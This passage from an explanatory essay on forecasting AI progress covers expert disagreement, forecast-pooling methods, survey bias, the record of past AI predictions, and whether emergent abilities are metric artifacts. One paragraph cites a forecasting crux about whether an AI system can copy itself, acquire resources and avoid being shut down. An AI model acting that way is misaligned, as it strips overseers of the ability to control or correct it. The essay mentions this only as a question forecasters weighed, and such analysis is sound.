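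Adam Elga calls this the equal-weight view. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), he argues that before hearing the answers, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong. Hearing the answers shouldn't change that. The friend who got $43 can't trust it more just because it's their own answer, since the other friend can say the same about $45.

Thomas Kelly defended a more steadfast view in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). Suppose the evidence supports a 20% credence, and one person reasons correctly to 20% while another makes a mistake and arrives at 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, regardless of how well each reasoned. Kelly thinks the first person may stay near 20% because the evidence supports it. But the person who made the mistake also feels like the one who reasoned correctly, so Kelly's view helps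 only people who can tell whether they made the mistake.

People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive by 2040 often also disagree about whether benchmarks mean much, whether intelligence is a single scale, and whether trends in computing can last. Elga noticed the same pattern in disputes about abortion. Each side thinks the other is wrong about so many related questions that it doesn't regard the other as equally reliable, so the equal-weight view doesn't tell it to split the difference. This makes it rather easy to dismiss the other side. But people can still ask how an outsider who hadn't taken a side would judge both groups' training and records. For most pairs of serious AI forecasters, the outsider would find little difference.

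Deference can also go too far. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized what he called modest epistemology, the habit of assuming that you can't know better than the experts or the majority. He thought it stopped people from looking at the arguments and noticing when a whole field held an opinion for a bad reason. Gregory Lewis replied in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) that people who trust their own judgement over the experts' are usually wrong, even when they are sure they are the exception.

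Lewis is probably right about lay readers, but modesty among experts makes surveys of their opinions less informative. Suppose ten researchers each study different evidence, but each moves to the group's average before answering a survey. The survey then records the same opinion ten times, and a researcher who has found something important hardly affects the result. It would help if experts gave two numbers, one based only on their own evidence and one that also accounts for what everyone else thinks. Survey organizers could then pool the first numbers, while experts use the second to make their own decisions.

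### Turning two numbers into one

Someone who gives two experts equal weight still has to combine their numbers. If one gives AGI by 2045 a 90% chance and the other gives it 1%, the simple average is 45.5%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The first expert's odds are 9 to 1, or 9, and the second's are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Multiplying them gives 0.0909, and the square root of that is about 0.30. Odds of 0.30 to 1 are a probability of 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23%.

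Two respectable methods give 45.5% and 23% because they treat extreme answers differently. If the second expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the simple average falls only from 45.5% to 45%, while the other method falls from 23% to about 3%. A reader should want the pooled figure to fall if they think the second expert has good grounds for such a small number, but not if they suspect the expert chose it just to express scorn.

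One clear advantage of using the odds is that the result is the same whether the forecasts are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both experts learn something that is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2045 as if it isn't. They move to about 99% and 9%, and their simple average becomes 54%. Pooling first and then updating the 45.5% would instead give 89%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 75% in either order.

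The simple average suits a different case, in which one expert has the right model of the world, the other is badly wrong, and the reader can't tell which is which. If the right figure is equally likely to be 90% or 1%, the reader's overall probability is 45.5%.

Both methods give too low a probability when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each reaches 50% for a reason the other doesn't know about. Each reason multiplied the odds by 9, so someone who knew both reasons would multiply the odds by 81 and reach 90%, not 50%. This rarely applies fully to AI, because most forecasters have seen the same graphs.

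Adamczewski couldn't pool the survey data using the geometric mean of the odds, because in nearly every year many of the fitted forecasts were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%. He estimated that the simple average gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean of the odds after every answer below 10% is changed to 10% and every answer above 90% to 90%. The simple average therefore loses much of the information in confident answers.

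A pooled forecast doesn't show how far apart the experts are. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of the researchers gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do every task or occupation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%, so the figure in the middle may be one that few of them believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the questions put to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. Even a reader who knew which expert to trust would therefore still be left with about half of the uncertainty.

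### Thirty-one hours and eighty hours

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts and forecasters would agree about AI risk if they had to listen to one another properly. It brought together AI experts who were worried about catastrophe and superforecasters who mostly weren't for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Vox reports that the participants read new material and argued with the other side in moderated discussions. The median expert spent 31 hours on this and the median superforecaster spent 80.

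The experts and superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse before 2100. The experts' estimate went from 25% to 20%, and the superforecasters' went from 0.1% to 0.12%. The experts' odds were about 330 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 210 times at the end. On the equal-weight view, the two groups should have finished much closer together, so either they didn't regard one another as equally reliable or they didn't follow that view.

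The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. The most informative one was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Pairs of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points on average, and this crux reduced the gap by only 1.2 points, so most of the disagreement wasn't about the next few years.

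The disagreement was largely about starting points. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The superforecasters thought it was the claim that a species which has survived for hundreds of thousands of years would die out this century, while the experts thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines more intelligent than themselves. The two groups were using different reference classes, and reading more about current AI systems won't show which one fits.

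The two sides also disagreed about capabilities, but mainly about how long they would take. The superforecasters generally expected human-level AI later than the experts did. Some thought that it needed new methods, or that robots would have to match human hands as well as human minds. Nothing in this requires anyone to think human-level AI impossible, and in the institute's 2026 panel the experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts for AGI. (The panel covers a much wider range of experts than the worried ones in the 2024 study, so the comparison is loose.)

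A low estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of whether someone expects powerful AI. Hadshar, writing with the institute about its 2022 forecasting tournament, reports that superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to just 1% when they had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. They evidently thought that people would very probably survive AGI, so quoting them as sceptics about AGI misreads them.

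A high estimate of the risk, on the other hand, does imply something about capabilities. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He must therefore also put the chance that AI will be able to do so by 2036 above 10%. If he thought an AI with that ability had a one-in-four chance of using it, he would have to put the chance of the ability itself above 40%.

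### Who enters the field and who answers

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to spend their careers working on it, which can skew surveys of experts. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median of 90%. The hundred most-cited AI authors gave 50%, and the other two groups gave 55% and 60%.

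The overall median of 75% was higher than the median in three of the four groups. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses, partly because 65% of the people invited from them replied, compared with 29% of the top authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so those people knew who was asking. The groups were much closer on dates, giving human-level machines a 50% chance by years between 2040 and 2050. Enthusiasm for AGI seems to have affected what people expected to happen after human-level machines arrived more than when they expected them to arrive.

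AI Impacts avoids the worst of this problem by writing to everyone it can find who published at certain venues. But only 15% replied in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. If 90% don't reply and half of those who do hold some opinion, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Evidence that the people who don't reply resemble those who do would narrow that range.

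AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers quite a lot of such evidence. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people for their time, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average person to take part. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely, and since they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

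Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics who object to how the survey words its questions about extinction, and to the attention that the effective altruism movement gives to speculative AI risks. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. That is a good answer about extinction, but it doesn't show that those respondents would also have given the same dates for high-level machine intelligence as everyone else.

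The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues where it finds respondents. People who know how to build AI don't necessarily know how to forecast it, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents.

Superforecasters' record comes mainly from questions about politics and economics that resolve fairly soon, and Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that their accuracy extends to AI or to the distant future. They may be less prone than AI researchers to the groupthink of one field. But they are a small social group who discuss forecasts with one another, so agreement among eighty superforecasters is much weaker evidence than agreement among eighty people who formed their opinions independently.

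### What insiders know and what they gain

Laboratory staff see evidence that nobody else has, including unreleased models, failed experiments and plans for the next year. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI laboratory heads about imminent superintelligence. Either the heads know something that the panel doesn't, or they have reasons to exaggerate, or both.

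An executive who says that AGI is near may attract investors and recruits. Suppose executives would say so 90% of the time if AGI were near and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a credence of 20% to about 27%. The statement would be much stronger evidence from somebody who gained nothing by making it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

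A company that fears regulation could also have a financial reason to make its work sound unremarkable. Jacob Coxon did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, he claims that both companies play down the potential power of what they are building. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he denied that the warnings were marketing and said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible to the press.

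Marketing is a poor explanation for Coxon's warning, because Coxon had just quit the job. But a sincere warning can still be wrong, and the researchers who resign publicly are not a representative sample, since those who aren't alarmed stay in their jobs and don't make the news. If one researcher in 500 would resign with a public warning whether or not superintelligence was close, an industry with 10,000 researchers would produce twenty such warnings.

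The interviews with Phuong have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded 22 people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and SMARTmania reports that Palisade had published 12 of the interviews. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and it admits that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety staff are over-represented. The series shows that some well-placed people expect superintelligence and fear it, but it doesn't show what share of their colleagues do.

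Insiders' private knowledge also becomes less useful the further ahead they forecast. Someone who has used a model due out next spring knows a lot about what AI will be able to do then, and perhaps something about the year after. But they are mostly reasoning from the same trends as everyone else when they predict whether AI will stall before 2045. It therefore makes sense to give a lot of weight to insiders' claims about what a model can do today, provided someone can check them, and much less to their claims about distant dates.

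### What a lay reader can do

A reader can begin by turning everyone's answers into credences in roughly the same claim. For AGI by 2036, the panel's experts are at about 15%, judging from their 20% by 2039. The AI Impacts survey's 50% by 2042 suggests something like 35% by 2036, and Metaculus's date of 2032 suggests perhaps 60%. (These are rough readings, and the definitions still differ.)

The panel is recent and defines AGI precisely, so it could get half of the weight and the other two a quarter each. The weighted average is then 31%, compared with 37% under equal weights. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 28% and 34%, respectively. The pooling method matters much less here than it did for 90% and 1%, because none of the three numbers is extreme.

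Those figures are higher than the 19% we got by updating Davidson's base rate on measured progress. Averaging the two estimates is safer than multiplying the odds again, because most of the experts have seen METR's graph too, so their forecasts aren't independent evidence. A reader who trusts both methods equally would end up at about 25%. A reader can stay nearer 19% if they have a reason to discount the experts, such as thinking that people who enter AI tend to be believers, but disliking the experts' answer isn't enough.

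A reader without technical knowledge can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent with each other. The panel's experts forecast that METR's 80% record would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which meant doubling about every seven months. Yet their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, which implies that later doublings take between two and a half and three years each. Perhaps they foresee a sharp slowdown, in which case a reader should be able to find it in their reasons. The superforecasters' date for eight-hour tasks was 2028 and the general public's was 2037. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, a reader should give somewhat less weight to whoever expected the slowdown, including to their dates for AGI.

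## How past predictions about AI have turned out

People on both sides of the argument about whether advanced AI will come soon cite past predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. According to Hadshar's summary of their teams' written arguments, those who doubted advanced AI was near said people had always been bad at predicting it. Those who expected it soon said recent progress had been faster than predicted. Both claims are true, because people have made different mistakes in different kinds of prediction.

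### Forecasts that were too optimistic

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the Dartmouth workshop, asking for money to bring ten men together for two months the following summer. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves. They didn't promise a human-level machine by September, though people sometimes claim they did. Even so, it took more than sixty years to build a computer that could hold an ordinary conversation about almost anything.

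Herbert Simon, an economist who attended the workshop, was much bolder. In 1958 he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a computer could beat the champion, but it took 39 years, nearly four times as long as they predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but 61 years later they still can't.

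Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's language models), told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) pointed out that AI hadn't replaced any radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. That would have been a much better prediction, but radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, which a program that reads scans doesn't do.

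### Doubts that aged badly

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is famous for saying that computers would never play good chess, but he denied saying it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) he wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was true of the programs he knew about. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. But he also thought that good players depend on a feel for the whole board that rules and calculation can't replace, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion largely by calculation. Dreyfus was much more accurate about language and everyday understanding, where the methods of the 1960s failed for the reasons he gave.

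Scott Alexander accuses Steven Pinker of having doubted each generation of language models, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The clearest example is Pinker's essay in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether every larger model would avoid the blunders of the last. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one. ChatGPT came out five months later, and in June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that relied on cases it had invented. Pinker was wrong about who would use the technology, but right that it was unreliable.

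In early 2023 Pinker asked ChatGPT whether Mabel, who was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was alive at noon. It answered that nobody had specified this. Alexander lists this example along with Pinker's remark that "I doubt it will improve exponentially". But in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker says in the same sentence that it will improve. He also expected training on human feedback to reduce the models' blunders, but not to end them. Alexander's charge that Pinker thought further progress implausible is therefore unfair to the 2023 interview, though it is stronger against the 2022 essay. Pinker's larger claim, that machines will probably always beat people at some things and lose at others, has no date, so nobody can score it yet.

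The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made more specific claims in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient in January 2020. He reported that GPT-2 answered five when asked to add one trophy to two, and 24 when asked how many cookies were on four plates with one cookie each. He credited the model with fluent prose and several other strengths, but concluded that learning from text alone had so far failed despite having every advantage. He thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3 appeared that May, and language models went on to become a major commercial success.

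In his 2022 Nautilus article, Marcus suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He cited research in which larger models improved less, or not at all, on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He had already written in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning* that the field "may well be approaching a wall", and said he had anticipated this in 2012. If the warning is read as a forecast that progress would soon slow, it was wrong. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 article was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and that claim is still open. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and tools such as calculators and code, so progress after 2022 doesn't show what scaling alone would have done.

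Marcus made a better prediction in June 2022. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would need only a day with GPT-4 to find lots of failures in physical, causal and other reasoning. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected GPT-4 to have such failures too. Aaronson noticed that their probabilities for the bets they had proposed for 2030 weren't very far apart either, though they disagreed loudly.

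The tests in this dispute also had a selection problem. Marcus and Davis first tried their GPT-3 questions on a game that ran on a version of the same model, and left out the ones it answered well. Their examples show that GPT-3 had certain weaknesses, but not how often it failed. Alexander then took six questions that the original GPT-3 had failed and found that a newer version got four of them clearly right. Davis objected that retesting only the failures can't show whether the model has got worse at other questions. Even a model that randomly gets each question right half the time would on average get three of six earlier failures right on a retest, without having improved.

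When GPT-4 came out, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that the model correctly answered all the questions Alexander had quoted. Some readers suspected that the questions had been in its training data. One reader reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is some evidence that it hadn't simply memorised the answers.

*No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022) quotes Aaronson as saying that he "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution". He had thought it one of the stupidest theories he had ever heard that human-level AI would appear once computers matched the brain's processing power, because somebody would still have to work out what to do with that power. The objection was reasonable, but he missed how much people could get out of fairly simple methods once they had enough computing power.

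### Ninety-five predictions

People remember the famous quotations because they were so wrong, so a handful of them can't show how predictors do in general. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had collected them from books, papers and news stories. Armstrong and Sotala turned each of the 95 predictions that gave a timeline into a single date for human-level AI.

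More than a third of the predicted dates for AI fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, and the same was true of the predictions that had already failed. This supports the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala also checked whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them, and found no sign of it.

A forecaster can rationally say every year that AI is twenty years away. Someone who gives AI a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year should always put the 50% date twenty years ahead, because 0.966^20 is about 0.5. But each year without AI should lower that 3.4%, as in Davidson's model, so the 50% date should gradually move more than twenty years ahead.

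Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked almost the same as everyone else's. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so the study doesn't support the claim that experts know no more than amateurs. In the corrected data, people who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did.

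The set of predictions is also biased towards early dates. A person who expects AI in 2300 has little reason to write an article about it, and AI Impacts found that surveys gave median dates about a decade later than voluntary public statements did. Everyone who predicted that AI would arrive before 2000 was wrong because nobody had built it by then, so these predictions do not count as dozens of separate failures.

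### Forecasts with scores

The best evidence comes from probability forecasts that were later scored. In August 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt organised forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly fast. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%. According to Sarma and colleagues, the superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Metaculus users and Steinhardt were the best calibrated.

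The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to what happened in AI. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

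| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But language models improved quickly at everything, so someone who underestimated them on one test was likely to underestimate them on all four. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and a combined ratio between 3 and 10 seems more sensible.

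Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated software that was improving quickly, but they were too optimistic about climate technology, which relied on equipment that somebody had to build and pay for. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

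Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which helped both rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

According to Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky also made a forecast, of more than 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky, who gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did. Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was slightly different because it asked about a language model that the public could use, and its 15 forecasters had a median date of November 2025.

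Forecasts about harder mathematics show why the wording of a question matters. The Millennium Prize problems are famous unsolved problems, each with a $1 million prize, and Alexander says an internal OpenAI model has solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. A Metaculus question about this kind of event, listed in Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed publication. A correct proof could therefore exist for a year or more before the question resolved, and a proof that needed substantial human help wouldn't count. Someone who took the Metaculus date as a forecast of when AI would first be able to find such a proof would expect it too late.

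More recent benchmark forecasts have been better, though not always. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, they were 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had focused on the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend, and many had expected companies to be reluctant to report high scores. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert on its newer panel still seemed to be substantially underestimating benchmark progress.

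*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three others published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake of predicting progress that was too fast. They later graded it and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on the things they could measure, an estimate they then raised to about 75%. In the scenario, AI becomes better at programming than any human in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months (23 / 0.65), which moves it to March 2028. At 75%, it would happen around November 2027. These estimates call for some caution because the forecasters graded their own work, but they did publish specific predictions and then report that they had been too fast.

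### Experts who said it couldn't be done

When experts doubt that AI will achieve something, somebody usually cites three failed predictions. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1782 the astronomer Jérôme Lalande declared human flight impossible, a year before the Montgolfier brothers' balloon carried two men over Paris.

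The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described this pattern in what people now call his first law. It holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call it impossible.

Stories about experts who wrongly called something impossible are a badly biased sample, because people rarely tell stories about the experts who were right. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual-motion machines and attempts to square the circle with ruler and compass. It has been right for 250 years, and few people have heard of the decision. Suppose that experts have called 1,000 things impossible and were wrong about 50 of them. If people remember 40% of the mistakes and one in a thousand of the correct denials, they will remember about 20 mistakes and one success. Experts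 who were right 95% of the time will then seem to have been wrong about 95% of the time.

Aaronson notes that in February 2020 many people dismissed the new coronavirus because the obvious extrapolation led to a conclusion that seemed absurd, and that they regretted it by March. But he thinks outsiders often do better to dismiss alarming trends, as with the Y2K computer bug and the many disease outbreaks that fizzled out.

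The same bias affects the examples sceptics like to cite. Simon's and Hinton's mistakes are famous because they were bold and wrong, while many correct predictions about computers have become too ordinary to quote. A complete list written in advance is a fairer test. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

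Wright was wrong about when people would fly, not whether they could, and he made his prediction after a disappointing season of glider tests. Rutherford and Lalande were roughly right about the methods they had in mind, but wrong to assume there were no others. Rutherford was talking about firing protons at atoms, which was a hopeless way to produce power, but Szilard's idea used neutrons. Lalande argued that a man would need impossibly large wings to fly, but the Montgolfiers used hot air. The Academy's ruling on perpetual motion has lasted because no machine can get around the conservation of energy, however it works.

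When an expert says AI can't do something, it helps to ask whether the argument rules out one method or all of them. Marcus's argument was mainly about scaling up language models without adding anything else. Even if he was right, he gave little reason to think no other method would work.

An expert's claim that something is impossible is still evidence that it is. Suppose experts call something impossible 90% of the time when it is impossible and 20% of the time when it is possible. Their denial then divides the odds that it is possible by 4.5, so someone who started at 50% should lower their estimate to about 18%, not raise it as Clarke's law implies.

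### What a track record is a record of

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI benchmark scores would rise, with *AI 2027* as the main exception. This is good evidence that forecasts of scores over the next year or two are also too low, unless forecasters have already corrected for the error.

Predictions about AI's effects on jobs and the physical world have more often overestimated how quickly change would come. Hinton's prediction about radiologists is one example. Another is Elon Musk's promise in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. People tend to forget that hospitals, regulators and factories can delay the use of a working system. But this record consists mostly of anecdotes, and Pinker's remark about email and legal briefs is a clear underestimate.

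Neither record helps much in predicting the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other people would say, because nobody would know the answers for decades. Hadshar notes that skill at this may be a sign of general accuracy, but that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. It could just as easily come from knowing how one's colleagues think.

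The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1. So a forecaster who gives low probabilities to dramatic events can look good for years before anyone finds out whether the probabilities were too low.

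### Correcting for a known bias

Suppose a group gives a benchmark result a 10% chance, and it happens. The group might have been unlucky, or it might regularly underestimate AI. A reader could start with a 50% chance that the group's odds are about right, a 25% chance that the true odds are usually four times as high, and a 25% chance that they are usually a quarter as high. The reader can then use Bayes's rule to work out how much the result should change these probabilities.

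| True odds compared with the group's | Starting weight | Chance of the result | Weight after one surprise | Weight after four independent surprises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter | 25% | 2.7% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| The same | 50% | 10% | 37% | 2% |
| Four times | 25% | 31% | 58% | 98% |

The next time this group gives a similar result a 10% chance, averaging the three possibilities with the new weights raises that to about 22% after one surprise, or about 30% after four independent surprises. For the tournament's superforecasters, the right figure is probably nearer 22%, because their four surprises had much the same cause.

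Applying the same correction to all of the group's forecasts would be a mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave AGI a chance of about 40% by 2050. If its experts underestimate AGI as badly as the last row of the table assumes, the true figure is 73%. If they overestimate it as badly as the first row assumes, because AGI has to handle real jobs and not just tests, the figure is 14%. Evidence from benchmarks supports the higher figure, and evidence from radiology supports the lower one. The benchmark record seems somewhat more relevant because the panel's definition is about what AI can do, not how many people use it, and this is a reason to raise the 40% slightly.

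AI researchers have seen their own forecasting mistakes, and the dates they forecast in surveys have moved much earlier. A reader who adjusts the latest forecasts for past errors may be repeating a correction the researchers have already made.

A reader who still wants to correct the panel might double its odds. This raises the panel's probability of AGI by 2036 from 15% to 26%, and the weighted average of the panel, the AI Impacts survey and Metaculus from 31% to 37%. Averaging that 37% with the 19% from base rates and measured progress gives 28%, up from 25%.

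## Why capabilities surprise: sudden jumps, hidden abilities and false readings

Forecasters underestimated scores on MATH and similar tests because AI models improved faster than expected. But a score can also surprise people when the model has improved at its usual pace, or hasn't improved at all. The scoring method can make steady progress look like a jump, a badly run test can miss an ability the model already had, and a model can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. It helps to know which of these has happened before changing how confident you are in a forecast.

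### How steady progress can look sudden

Language models get steadily and predictably better at predicting text as developers train them with more computing power, but their scores on particular tasks can jump suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and models beyond a certain size did much better. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion.

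When a language model fails at a task, a larger one may still succeed. One example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training might be to blame. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

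*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. Suppose a task has ten steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the task 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time (0.95^10). The table shows what happens if each generation of models makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

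| Generation | Gets one step right | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 98.75% | 88% | 53% |

Anyone who tested these models only on 50-step tasks would see almost complete failure for two generations and then a rapid rise in success, although the models improved at the same rate throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar when they tested real models on addition problems. According to Quanta Magazine, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement when they measured how much of the digit sequence a model predicted correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any pass mark can have this effect. If the pass mark is 50, a student whose marks rise gradually from 48 to 52 goes from failing to passing.

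Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation in 2022. They agreed that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, but pointed out that scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require the model to get a long chain of steps right. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found jumps on two well-known multiple-choice tests, even when they scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer, a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. The choice of metric therefore explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

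A smooth measure also isn't much help if nobody can use it to predict the score people care about. On six tasks, Wei and colleagues found that small models gave higher probabilities to the right answers well before their scores began to rise, but they couldn't tell from this when the rise would come. People often have good reason to care about the all-or-nothing score, since a computer program that is 95% correct may not run.

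### Predicting the jumps

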